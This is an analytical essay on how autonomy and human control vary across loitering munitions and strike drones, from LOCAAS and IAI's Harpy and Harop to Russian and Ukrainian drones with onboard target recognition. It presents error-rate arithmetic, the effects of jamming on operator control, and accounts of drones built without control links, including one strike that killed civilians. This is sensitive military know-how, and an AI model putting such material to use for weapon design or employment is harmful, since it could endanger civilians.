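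Errors can also repeat across a fleet, because every munition runs the same software. Jacques gives an example with three types of wrong object, which the software mistakes for targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, and 10% on average. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the chance that a second will do the same is 14.5%, because the object is probably one of the more confusing types. In a more severe case, an average error rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that the software always mistakes one model of lorry for a target, and that this model made up a thousandth of the vehicles in the tests. In a district where that model is common, every munition in the fleet would attack it, and checking with a second munition would not prevent the error.

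Requiring a second munition to confirm a target is valuable when the two munitions' errors are independent. In simulations by Jacques, two munitions had to identify an object as a target before either attacked it. At a high mistaken-attack rate of 0.05 per km², this raised the chance of destroying the target from 14% to 38%. At a tenth of that rate and with a more lethal warhead, it lowered the chance from 72% to 70%, because the pair more often rejected a real target. The simulations assumed independent errors, so the gain would be smaller for munitions that view the same object from the same angle with the same software. Jacques recommends offset flight paths and different directions of approach to reduce shared errors.

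An enemy can also use decoys to raise both d and p. Ten decoys in 100 km², each able to fool the software half the time, bring the mistaken-attack rate to 0.05 per km². A munition that searches the whole area and meets no real target is then more than 99% likely to attack a decoy. This may harm nobody, but it wastes the munition. A user who loses enough munitions this way will want stricter matching, which again makes the munition more likely to miss real targets. A sensor that did well against last year's decoys may also do badly against this year's, and earlier testing cannot rule that out.

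These calculations all use illustrative rates, and recognition software has improved a great deal since 2005. It is unclear how much of that improvement holds outside the test range, and recent public evidence bears on this only indirectly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that AI is playing a growing part in American military intelligence analysis and decision support, but expects wider adoption to be harder in physical autonomous systems, using drones as its case study. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) wants the Pentagon to certify autonomous weapons before it awards contracts, so that the armed forces and Congress learn in advance how reliable each one is and what is likely to make it fail. The proposal suggests that buyers often lack this knowledge today. As an advocacy group's argument rather than a measurement, it cannot show that p is high, but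 justifying a wider window still requires evidence that p is low where the munition will fly.

### The data link and the end of the programme

The obvious alternative to a perfect sensor was a data link that would let an operator look at the munition's image and decide whether to attack. Marzolf thought this would always make it clear who was accountable, and would let the operator reduce the risk of error and adapt to events. The original plan left the link out, mainly to save money. Work adds that a link would have created new vulnerabilities, presumably because an enemy could jam it or use it to find the munition.

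According to CSBA, the Air Force changed its mind some time after the powered programme began in 1998 and insisted on a data link, because the contrast with laser-guided bombs was unsettling. A crew dropping a laser-guided bomb can spoil the attack in the last seconds by switching off the laser. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that the programme had become the service's top priority in armament development, but that its future might depend on adding human control.

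Lockheed Martin showed that this was possible on 21 October 2005. According to Space War's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005), the munition was searching a planned area in Florida when an Air Force operator with a laptop redirected it by satellite to a moving vehicle elsewhere on the range. The operator could also tell it to break off or abort. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the company's count of five successful LOCAAS flights, one with a live warhead. If each flight searched 50 km², the five would cover only 250 km², and a munition with a mistaken-attack rate of 0.001 per km² would have a 78% chance of completing them without an error. Five successful flights therefore could not show that the munition was safe over a wide area.

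The programme still ended without the Air Force fielding the weapon. Robinson's *Smack 'em Flattens Targets* reported early in 2006 that it would terminate in the middle of that year. CSBA judged target recognition, which engineers had expected to be the hardest part, "surprisingly successful". It blamed the programme's end on senior officers' cultural reluctance to hand attack decisions to software, even within 50 km². Work says Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew.

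These accounts are not fully independent, because Work had been a senior fellow at CSBA and cites its history for this episode. The other source he cites is a Pentagon directive from 2012, which came six years after the decision and so could not have been a reason for it. Price may also have influenced the decision. By late 2005 the expected unit price had risen from $33,000 to about $75,000, even for an order of 50,000, although CSBA still considered that cheap compared with a cruise missile.

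"Cultural reluctance" probably understates the officers' case. At a rate of 0.01 mistaken attacks per km², which is plausible near roads, a search of 50 km² containing no real target has a 39% chance of ending in an attack on the wrong object. An officer who did not know the rate for the next war's terrain had good reason to hesitate. If that hesitation ended the programme, LOCAAS is evidence against the claim that weapons are given more authority as they become more capable, because the technology worked well in tests and leaders still refused to use it in an area smaller than a standard kill box.

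Endurance grew despite their refusal. Lockheed Martin was already offering a longer-range version, the Surveilling Miniature Attack Cruise Missile, without US government funding. Robinson reports that this version had a two-way data link and could loiter for more than two hours, whereas LOCAAS could search for 15 minutes.

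## Harpy, Harop and other loitering munitions: does longer endurance go with less human control?

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. The Harpy searched for hours and attacked on its own, and IAI was exporting it while the US Air Force was refusing to let LOCAAS search 50 km² without supervision. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, list China, India, South Korea and Turkey among its users. IAI then built the Harop, which can attack many more kinds of target and stay up at least as long, but it has a human operator. Longer endurance therefore does not always go with less human control.

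### The Harpy and the anti-radar missile

Before launch, the crew gives the Harpy a route, an area to circle and the frequency bands of the radars it may attack. Once there, it listens for a radar transmitting in one of those bands and dives on it without further approval. If the radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off the attack and goes back to circling. Bode and Watts quote Scharre as saying that the person launching a Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radars within a general area and period, and the Harpy picks the particular radar.

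The American HARM missile attacks the same kind of target but has far less time to find it. Brookings gives it a range of about 55 miles (90 km) and four and a half minutes between launch and detonation. CNAS (2015) explains that homing missiles have a narrow field of view and little ability to loiter, so the person who fires one is choosing a specific target.

Radar crews can exploit the HARM's short flight. According to StrategyPage, one of their oldest tricks is to transmit for perhaps a few seconds and switch off before the aircraft carrying the missile can get a fix. A crew can outlast a HARM by staying silent for five minutes, but to outlast a Harpy that can search for two and a half hours, it has to keep its radar off for all of that time, during which the radar protects nobody. Endurance is therefore the main reason to buy a Harpy, and a commander who allowed it only five minutes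 over the target area would gain little over firing a HARM.

Brookings gives the Harpy's endurance as two and a half hours, while Watts and Bode give nine. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a vendor's page, gives up to nine hours for the whole mission. The difference is probably due to an upgrade, because StrategyPage gives nine hours for the Harpy NG, a newer, longer-endurance version. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a brochure that uses the old name, advertises "longer range and extended loitering capability" but gives no endurance figure. At nine hours, the Harpy can stay in the air 120 times as long as a HARM.

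### How the family developed

IAI began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. It has daylight and infrared cameras and a two-way data link. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists uncrewed boats, command posts, supply depots, tanks and air-defence systems as targets and gives an endurance of nine hours. The Jerusalem Post's *IAI exhibits upgraded HAROP suicide drone for clients* gives up to six hours, and Fenix Insight's *Harop* gives six hours and a range of 1,000 km.

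Watts and Bode put the Harop's range at only 200 km. This figure and the 1,000 km one probably measure different things. Flying 1,000 km in six hours means an average of 167 km/h, a plausible speed for a small propeller aircraft, so the larger figure looks like the total distance flown. The smaller one may be the reach of the radio link, since Bode and Watts describe the Harpy's 200 km as a communication range. At 167 km/h, a Harop needs an hour and 12 minutes to fly 200 km, so if it can stay up for nine hours, it has at most seven hours and 48 minutes over a target area that far away.

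According to Bode and Watts, the operator can choose the area, redirect the munition in flight, inspect the target on video before authorising an attack, and call off the dive. The Jerusalem Post reported exercises in which the Harop loitered for several hours before the final choice of target. Under this kind of control, the munition has almost no autonomous phase, however long it flies. Supervision does not limit it to a narrow range of targets, though. Watts and Bode cite an Armenian defence ministry spokesman's statement that Azerbaijan used a Harop in 2016 against a bus carrying military volunteers, killing seven.

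IAI first showed the Harpy NG in 2016. Like the original, it hunts radars and needs no operator, but its seeker covers a wider range of frequencies. Watts and Bode report that if it cannot find its assigned target, it can attack a secondary one or ditch in a designated area, depending on how the crew programmed it. StrategyPage says an operator can steer a Harpy by video to a target that is not transmitting. Watts and Bode list no camera on the Harpy, although they say IAI developed a data link for choosing targets remotely.

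The Mini Harpy, which IAI unveiled in 2019, combines a radar seeker with cameras. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* gave its range as 100 km and its endurance as 120 minutes, and quoted an IAI executive saying it was for "fast-moving targets that 'blink' for a few seconds at a time". IAI's endurance figure has since fallen to at least 80 minutes on its website and one hour in its brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025), while the range is unchanged. The Mini Harpy is the newest member of the family and has the shortest endurance.

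Watts and Bode cite a report that the Mini Harpy can attack transmitting radars entirely by itself, while a person guides it by camera against other targets. IAI's current advertising does not make this distinction. The brochure describes "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types" and a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage. The website offers fully autonomous operation "as an option" and does not limit it to radar targets. When IAI exhibited the weapon in Washington in October 2025, Army Recognition's *AUSA 2025 IAI's Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears* (2025) described it as having man-in-the-loop control.

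### Narrow targets in place of narrow time and area

The best defence of the Harpy's long unsupervised search is that few things trigger an attack. As the LOCAAS analysis showed, the expected number of mistaken attacks is the rate of such attacks per square kilometre multiplied by the area searched. A munition that looks for vehicle shapes can mistake a tractor or a bus for a target. The Harpy looks for air-defence radar signals, which tractors and buses don't transmit, so its rate should be much lower.

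Suppose a munition that targets vehicles makes 0.001 mistaken attacks per km² searched, and one that homes in on radar signals makes a hundredth as many. The first would make an average of 0.1 mistaken attacks in a search of 100 km². The second could search 10,000 km² with the same average. A commander can therefore limit target types tightly, instead of time and area, and expect the same number of mistakes. These rates are illustrative because nobody publishes the real ones.

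The exchange has weaknesses. A frequency band may identify a type of radar but not its owner, which matters where a neutral country or an ally uses the same model. A narrow target type also does little to protect people near a genuine target. The Harpy has no camera, so it cannot distinguish a radar in an empty field from one beside a clinic. The crew may have checked the area before launch, but a lorry-mounted radar can move into a village during a nine-hour search. After that, the attack stops only if the radar stops transmitting. The risk to bystanders therefore grows with the length of the search, even if the munition never misidentifies a radar.

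An upgrade can also loosen the limits on search time and target type together. If the Harpy NG really raised endurance from two and a half hours to nine, it can search 3.6 times the area at the same speed and sensor width. If its wider frequency coverage also doubled the number of innocent transmitters in a given area that it might confuse with a target, the expected number of mistakes would be 7.2 times as high, unless the software improved. The original argument for a long search was that the target type was very narrow, and that argument would need checking again.

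With the Harop, IAI relaxed the limits on both target types and time, and compensated by adding a person who looks at each target.

### What the pair does to the idea of a ratchet

The Harop came later than the original Harpy and, on the figures above, flies between 2.4 and 3.6 times as long, but it needs more human approval to attack. This doesn't fit a simple ratchet, in which newer munitions with longer endurance need less approval.

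The Harpy has had few imitators, which supports the same conclusion. A writer for Just Security, a law and policy forum, asked why it was the only loitering weapon in use that searched a wide area and attacked by itself, when many countries had built several kinds of automatic protection for vehicles. The Harpy's technique is simple and decades old, so a lack of technology cannot be the whole explanation. The Harpy now has at least one near-copy, Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which Watts and Bode expected to enter service after 2025.

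IAI may have given the Harop an operator because software in 2009 was not good enough to recognise a command post on video, which is much harder than recognising a radar by its signal. If so, buyers may lose interest in the operator once software can do the job. IAI's stated reason is to avoid collateral damage, which would still apply if the software were excellent. The newer Mini Harpy's optional autonomy fits the first explanation somewhat better.

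IAI also still sells the Harpy alongside the Harop. It markets the Harpy as "fully autonomous" and the Harop as human-supervised, and customers choose between them. The pair therefore counts against the claim that a weapon's authority to attack without human approval always widens with endurance. It is much weaker evidence that anything stops that authority from widening, since the Harpy stayed on the market and its endurance grew.

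### When the Harop loses its link

The operator's control depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam. IAI advertises that the Harop "overcomes challenges in communication with its immunity to GNSS jamming". Immunity to jamming of satellite navigation (GNSS) helps the munition stay inside its assigned area, but does not protect the link that carries video to the operator and orders back. IAI does not say in the brochure what a Harop does when that link fails.

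Human control depends on what the munition does when it loses contact with its operator. If a Harop needs approval for each attack, it cannot strike while jammed, and the user wastes an expensive weapon. If the operator can only veto attacks, jamming blocks the veto and the attack goes ahead. Bode and Watts describe an operator who selects and authorises the target, so the Harop seems to need approval, which is the safer arrangement. Even so, the link may fail after approval, and the operator then could not stop the attack if an ambulance pulled up beside the target during the dive.

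The munition might also switch to searching on its own. Bode and Watts think the Harop may be technically able to attack without human assessment, although its users currently keep a person in the loop. Published accounts disagree about its sensors, which determine what it would attack. Airforce Technology lists an anti-radar homing system as well as cameras. Bode and Watts cite an account of the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh in which Azerbaijan flew old remote-controlled biplanes towards Armenian air defences as bait, and Harops homed in on the radars that tracked them. But IAI calls the Mini Harpy the only loitering munition with both an anti-radar seeker and cameras, which would mean that the Harop has no anti-radar seeker. IAI's claim is doubtful, because Watts and Bode list both on the Chien Hsiang.

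A Harop with a radar seeker could carry on as a Harpy does, attacking only radars. With only cameras, it would have to recognise tanks and depots by their appearance and would have the same problem with look-alikes as LOCAAS.

Long endurance need not reduce human control while a munition's communication link works, but it makes the stored instructions for a lost link far more important. Bad instructions can do more harm if the munition can fly for longer. If a nine-hour munition loses contact after one hour and starts searching by itself, it could attack unsupervised for up to eight hours, compared with less than fifteen minutes for a munition that can only fly for fifteen.

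A second way to send orders would help operators keep control. Autonomy Global's *IAI's Advanced HAROP Loitering Munition Gets Stealth Upgrade and Naval Integration* reports a version with better satellite links, which let operators control it beyond the line of sight. An enemy may be able to jam satellite links too. Bode and Watts want states to consider munitions that deactivate or destroy themselves when they lose contact. A similar rule already applies to some mines.

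### What Bode and Watts recorded

The Harpy and the Harop are only two designs from one company. Bode and Watts studied 24 munitions from makers in ten countries. They chose eight from Israel and four from the United States, because companies there had led the field, and added weapons from newer producers such as Turkey, Poland and China. They favoured weapons that had seen combat, but included a few that never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow. They left out weapons used by armed groups. They also left out Iran's Shahed-136, because they had too little data on its autonomy and doubted that it was a loitering munition.

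For each munition they recorded the users, endurance, range, sensors, warhead and target types. They also described, without scoring, what the machine does in flight, what it does in an attack, and what the operator does. They relied on makers and defence ministries where possible, and otherwise on the press, other catalogues and social media.

All 24 munitions appeared to have some automatic navigation, and makers or others described at least eight as having software that recognises targets or other objects. Fourteen could carry warheads for use against people, and makers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. Bode and Watts also found that since the early 2010s designers had moved towards small munitions that soldiers can carry. These usually fly for less time than a Harpy, so the time limit tightened while the choice of targets widened from radars to vehicles and people. The Harpy has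 the opposite combination of longer endurance and a narrower choice of targets, so it is hard to argue that every limit loosens together.

The following table covers eight munitions, all outside the Harpy and Harop lines except the Green Dragon, a small relative of the Harop. The entries for the Chien Hsiang, Devil Killer and Green Dragon come from Watts and Bode, and the rest come from Bode and Watts.

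| Munition | Endurance | Main targets | Operator's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Ghost (United States) | Up to 6 hours | Armoured vehicles | Appears to approve attacks |
| Chien Hsiang (Taiwan) | 5 hours | Radars and air defences | Possibly none after launch |
| Devil Killer (South Korea, never sold) | 4 hours | Artillery and hovercraft | Unclear; press reports said it found targets automatically |
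| Green Dragon (Israel) | About 90 minutes | Targets for infantry and special forces, including in towns | Stays in the loop and can abort |
| Warmate (Poland) | Up to 60 minutes | Light armour, fortifications and infantry | Assesses the target before the attack |
| Drone40 (Australia) | Up to 60 minutes | Soldiers and light vehicles | Must authorise every attack, according to the maker |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | Up to 30 minutes | Light vehicles, parked aircraft and radars | Carries out the attack, according to the maker since 2021 |
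| Switchblade 300 (United States) | Up to 15 minutes | Soldiers and light vehicles | Designates a target, which the munition then tracks |

The munitions that fly for 90 minutes or less all nominally have an operator, while two of the three that fly for longer may not need one. This is at most an association. On the longer endurance figures, the Harpy and the Harop would both be at the top of the table, at nine hours each, but with opposite entries in the last column. Target type may explain the pattern better, since the Harpy and the Chien Hsiang both target radars. Size may also matter, because a larger airframe holds more fuel and can fly beyond radio range, which gives designers a reason to make it independent of an operator. The 24 munitions were also chosen partly for their prominence, so they cannot represent all loitering munitions.

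### How much control an operator really has

Bode and Watts argue that the quality of human control may be poor even where a person gives the final approval. Soldiers often use the smaller munitions close to the fighting, under stress and with little time, and may trust whatever target the software suggests. In earlier research on air defence, Bode and Watts studied the 2003 Iraq war, in which American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, as an example of how such pressure makes human supervision fail.

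Workload adds to the problem. The Warmate's maker says one operator can control ten at once. If each presented one possible target every five minutes, the operator would have to make a decision every thirty seconds on average.

Bode and Watts's argument about area is less convincing. The anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions they surveyed have ranges of 5 to 50 km, so they reason that a strike might fall anywhere within a radius of up to 50 km. A circle with a 50 km radius covers about 7,850 km², but that is only the area the munition could reach. The area in which a strike may happen is much smaller if an operator must pick each target or the commander has authorised only one valley.

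Bode and Watts admit several limits to their evidence. Public information has gaps, especially on Taiwanese weapons, and the rules of engagement are mostly secret. Companies may exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down before bodies such as the United Nations. The catalogue also describes its weapons only as they were in early 2023, so it cannot show whether human control over any particular weapon has declined.

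### How practice might lower the standard

In the theory behind the catalogue, Bode and Watts argue that the way armies use weapons can change the standard for human control, although people usually assume that governments agree on the standard first and armies then comply. Armies buy and use weapons in which software takes over a little more of the targeting from the operator, without open debate about each step. After enough use, the operator's reduced role comes to count as an acceptable form of human control, and some governments at the Geneva talks cite existing weapons as examples of good practice.

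Under this theory, the standard for human control would itself loosen over time without tightening again. Suppose an army gives operators two minutes to assess a target, later one minute, and then thirty seconds. Each change may seem small, although the final time limit is a quarter of the first. A rule that required "human control" without defining it would permit every step. Control could therefore weaken while everyone still says that a person is in the loop.

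The best test case in Bode and Watts's report is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. In 2018 its maker, STM, advertised an autonomous mode and the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget" at coordinates. In 2021 a United Nations panel on Libya wrote that forces there had used lethal autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. After worldwide press coverage, STM described autonomy as a navigation aid and said the operator carried out every attack. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only its wording, without changing the technology.

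That episode supports Bode and Watts's distrust of brochures, but it doesn't fit well with the idea of a falling standard. STM evidently thought that customers or governments would object to a weapon that attacked people without approval, and it backed down publicly. Bode and Watts themselves describe direct human control as a widely accepted principle, so the stated standard has held. Their case depends on what operators do in practice, such as how long they look at a target and how often they reject one. Figures on this could show a decline, but neither the report nor the catalogue contains them.

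Bode and Watts ask states to disclose more about how operators work and train. They also want limits on duration, area, surroundings and target types to apply together. Under such rules, states could no longer justify a long search over a wide area by restricting the weapon to a narrow target type.

### Whether a built-in capability proves anything

The most direct objection is that a weapon's ability to attack alone does not show that anyone has let it do so. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Bode and Watts quote, points out that companies talk up autonomous features that often only correct the flight path or steer towards a target a person has identified. The Switchblade 300 in the table is one such weapon. Even for systems like the Harpy, Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether anyone has used the autonomous mode. The United Nations panel on Libya did not state which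 mode the Kargu-2 was in, or that it had killed anyone, and STM denied that the weapon could choose a target and attack without an operator.

Bode and Watts accept that they cannot show that the autonomous capability has been used, but they argue that it still matters because only a small step separates it from use. An official at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". If a change of software or orders is enough, an army could take that step in the middle of a war, and outsiders would struggle to notice. This is a good reason to regulate early, but it is weak evidence that human control has already declined, because the same facts would hold if every crew approved every attack.

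IAI's 2025 advertising adds only a little evidence on this question. The Harop still has a human operator and the Harpy still does not. IAI advertises autonomy as a feature of the Mini Harpy, which is stronger evidence of demand than an unadvertised software capability would be. But IAI had already said in 2019 that the Mini Harpy could operate autonomously or under human control, so the newer brochures do not show that human control has decreased since then. IAI also does not say whether any customer has used the autonomous mode in combat, or for how much of the flight.

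## Strike drones in the Russia-Ukraine war: long flights and the length of the autonomous phase

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, each side takes apart the other's crashed drones and can check whether an operator could have been in contact with them. These examinations are better evidence than makers' brochures, which do not show whether anyone has used a loitering munition's autonomous mode in combat.

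In March 2025, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that autonomy, as the US military defines it, was not yet present on the battlefield. In April 2026, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

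A drone can fly without an operator and still not choose its own target. It may navigate to coordinates that a crew loaded before launch, or follow a lorry that a pilot marked on a screen. In both cases a person picked the target, so the flight has no autonomous phase, however long it lasts. News reports often obscure this difference by calling many different machines "AI drones".

### Holding a target that a person picked

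The most common strike drones in the war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. In versions with terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target and software steers the drone into it. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on the first CSIS study, put this final run at 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 4 to 36 seconds at 100 km/h.

The autonomous phase has grown longer. According to CSIS, the distance at which Ukrainian software could recognise a target rose from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and 2 km in the best conditions. Few drones had such software at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for medium-range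 ones.

Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that costs about $50,000, also depends on people to pick its targets. In the attacks CSIS describes, a reconnaissance drone finds a target, and operators at a ground station select it and send its position and image to the Lancet. One operator described a feature that "takes over and does the job" on the final approach. Ukrainian specialists doubt that the software always takes over. They studied footage said to show a Lancet chasing a fast naval drone, and thought the manoeuvres looked like a person was steering.

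The Molniya, a much cheaper Russian drone made of foam and plywood, uses the same kind of guidance. It originally cost about $300, and the Molniya-2 version can fly up to 80 km. Once the operator has locked on to a target, the software tracks a moving shape that contrasts with its background, but does not classify it as a tank or a bus, for example. Kohanets reported in October 2025 that Ukrainians had intercepted footage of this lock-on, so the drone was still transmitting video, presumably to an operator (*Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*). In May 2026 a Russian operator said that the Molniya-2 could finish an attack from about 500 metres after losing its link, according to www1.ru's *"Molniya-2" drones, invulnerable to electronic warfare, have received a new combat function* (2026).

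Better recognition software makes the human choice less clear-cut. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* said that the pilot may not see a target that the AI has already found from a kilometre away and marked with a box. A pilot who accepts that box approves an attack on a target the software proposed.

### How jamming moves the last human decision

Once jamming breaks a drone's radio link, nobody can choose a target or call off an attack, so the last human decision has to come before the break. The time between that decision and the strike is at least

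distance to the target when the link fails ÷ speed of the drone

A drone flying at 100 km/h travels without its control link for 18 seconds if the link fails 500 metres from the target, six minutes if it fails 10 km away, and 24 minutes if it fails 40 km away.

It matters most whether the link fails before or after the target comes into view. If the software can lock on from 1 km and jamming starts 500 metres from the target, the pilot has already marked the target and the drone only has to keep tracking it. If jamming starts at 10 km, the pilot can't yet see a target to mark. The army must then give up the strike, attack fixed coordinates, find a link that survives the jamming, or let the drone look for a target. A modest increase in the reach of jamming can therefore mean that a drone has to choose its own target, instead of guiding itself for a few seconds to one the pilot marked.

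Russia has also tried to keep operators connected to their drones. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, reported that Russian forces were finishing tests of Molniyas on fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect. The cable requires a smaller warhead and reduces the range to about 20 km. A reconnaissance version of the Molniya reportedly uses Starlink satellites instead, according to CSIS. An army that loses a radio link can therefore still have a human choose the target, but the alternatives add expense or weight, or reduce range.

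### What the claimed hit rates measure

The best-known figures come from the first CSIS study, which drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Between 10 and 20% of strikes succeeded without autonomous guidance, and 70 to 80% with it. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, which is correct only if the rate without autonomous guidance was close to 20%, since an increase from 10% to 80% would be eightfold.

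CSIS adds that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. This roughly matches the percentages, since a 12% success rate means about eight drones per hit on average, and a 75% rate means between one and two. But the figures probably come from the same interviews, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

Manufacturers have a commercial interest in favorable figures, and CSIS does not present the percentages as coming from a controlled trial. Better crews may have received the guided drones first, or crews may have used them against easier targets. The standard for success was also loose, since Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular point. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions that another drone's automatic lock missed when small obstacles got in the way.

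The improvement is still large enough to explain why both armies wanted the software. But it reflects how often drones reach targets that people have marked, and doesn't measure how often the software would pick the wrong target if it searched alone. A drone could hit 80% of the vehicles it dives at even if one in ten of the vehicles it chose were a bus.

### The V2U and the Molniya without an antenna

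Russia's V2U is the best-documented drone that appears to search for targets on its own. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate said in June 2025 that it could search for and select targets autonomously, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Outside observers were cautious about this claim. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) called it a significant step "if these reports are true", and in *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, Calibre Defence expected "a lot of nuance" behind the assessment.

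Later wreckage strengthened the claim. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems through which an operator could have contacted them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, according to CSIS. Within a few months, the last human decision had moved from some point during the flight to before launch. CSIS estimates the range of the electric version at 40 to 60 km, while UNITED24 Media's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* gives up to 80 km. At 100 km/h, a 60 km flight takes 36 minutes.

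A V2U without a modem cannot have been steered by an operator, but it may not have selected its own target, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need a modem either. The evidence for target selection is the camera, the powerful onboard computer and Ukrainian analysis of the software, which reportedly recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. This incident is weaker evidence than it appears, because V2Us still carried modems that summer and an operator might have redirected them.

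In 2026 Russia brought this approach to the Molniya. On 3 July, Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) quoted a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, that drone detectors no longer protected people because the new version gave off no control signal. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026), this version carries only a camera and a computer, which handle navigation, search and the final attack.

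Three days later, one of these drones killed three civilians near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The fullest account is a *New York Times* report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). People had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once close, it selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks, according to Ukrainian officers and drone experts, but crashed into a wall on the way to it. On this account, the immediate cause of the deaths was the drone's failure to reach its target, a risk that no hit rate or test of recognition software would have captured.

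Reporters photographed computers inside two recovered drones, and the manufacturer, Nvidia, confirmed the model. Officials said that the computer from the fatal strike was unencrypted, so investigators could examine its stored terrain images and the types of target it had learned to recognise. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news site, the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The recovered hardware is therefore strong evidence that Russia flew drones with cameras and computers but no antennas. The evidence that the drone in the fatal strike picked its own target comes from Ukrainian investigators, who have better access than anyone else but belong to one side of the war.

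The drone's choice of target was also narrow in this case. It chose an object at a petrol station that people had selected, so the autonomous phase may have lasted only seconds. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov describes a much looser instruction, in which a crew can tell a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it detects. The autonomous phase could then last most of the flight.

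If a drone searches the last 40 km of its route and recognises targets up to 1 km to either side, it covers 80 km², more than the 50 km² that American officers would not let LOCAAS search unsupervised. If it recognises targets only up to 300 metres to either side, it covers 24 km². These are example calculations, not measurements of the V2U, but they show that a cheap drone can search a substantial area without flying for hours.

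The scale of Russian use is uncertain. Levytska reported "mass deployment" in July, but Kramer still called the system experimental in August. Beskrestnov is the source for much of the reporting on both the V2U and the Molniya, so several articles can reflect one person's assessment. The Russian experts in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), an article from the state broadcaster RT, agreed that Russia had made great progress, but this adds little evidence because they had reason to boast and Ukrainians have reason to warn.

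Future wreckage may reveal less. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds. The unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia partly made up for the missing records, but Euromaidan Press reports that an intercepted Molniya had a circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the cover.

### The Hornet and the Geran: long flights, disputed choices

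The Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against supply convoys, flies much further than the electric V2U. StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* (2026) gives a cruising speed of 99 km/h and a range of 150 km, or about an hour and a half in the air. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) gives a range of more than 200 km, or about two hours at the same speed. Rozouvan's defence source said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months.

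Militarnyi says that the Hornet's cameras can acquire a target from 300 to 500 metres away on average, which is 11 to 18 seconds before impact. If a person picks the target at that point, the flight has no autonomous phase, and the software then flies less than 0.5% of a 150 km route alone.

Sources disagree about whether the operator or the software picks the target. StrategyPage says the operator confirms targets the software has found. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said its crews used both the AI tools and the operator. But in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said the Hornet can select its target independently. The same article reports that nine of 13 strike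 videos showed attacks more than 80 km behind the front, which is evidence only of range.

The accounts would be compatible if operators confirm targets while the link works and the software selects them when the link fails. In that case, Russian jamming would determine how long the drone could select targets without an operator. If a Hornet with a 150 km range lost contact after 80 km, it could search for the remaining 70 km, or about 42 minutes. Whether it would do so depends on its stored instructions, as with the Harop. If they required it to crash or fly on to a set point, there would be no autonomous phase.

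*Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, calls these drones semi-autonomous. It reports that analysts counted 130 medium-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Dividing that count by the thousands of Hornets launched would not give a hit rate, because the launches came later and many strikes go unrecorded.

Russia's Geran drones, its versions of the Iranian Shahed, fly for hours but have generally attacked coordinates set before launch. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that they can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. This helps them when Ukraine jams satellite navigation, but does not by itself let them choose targets. Tomahawk missiles already used image matching in the 1980s.

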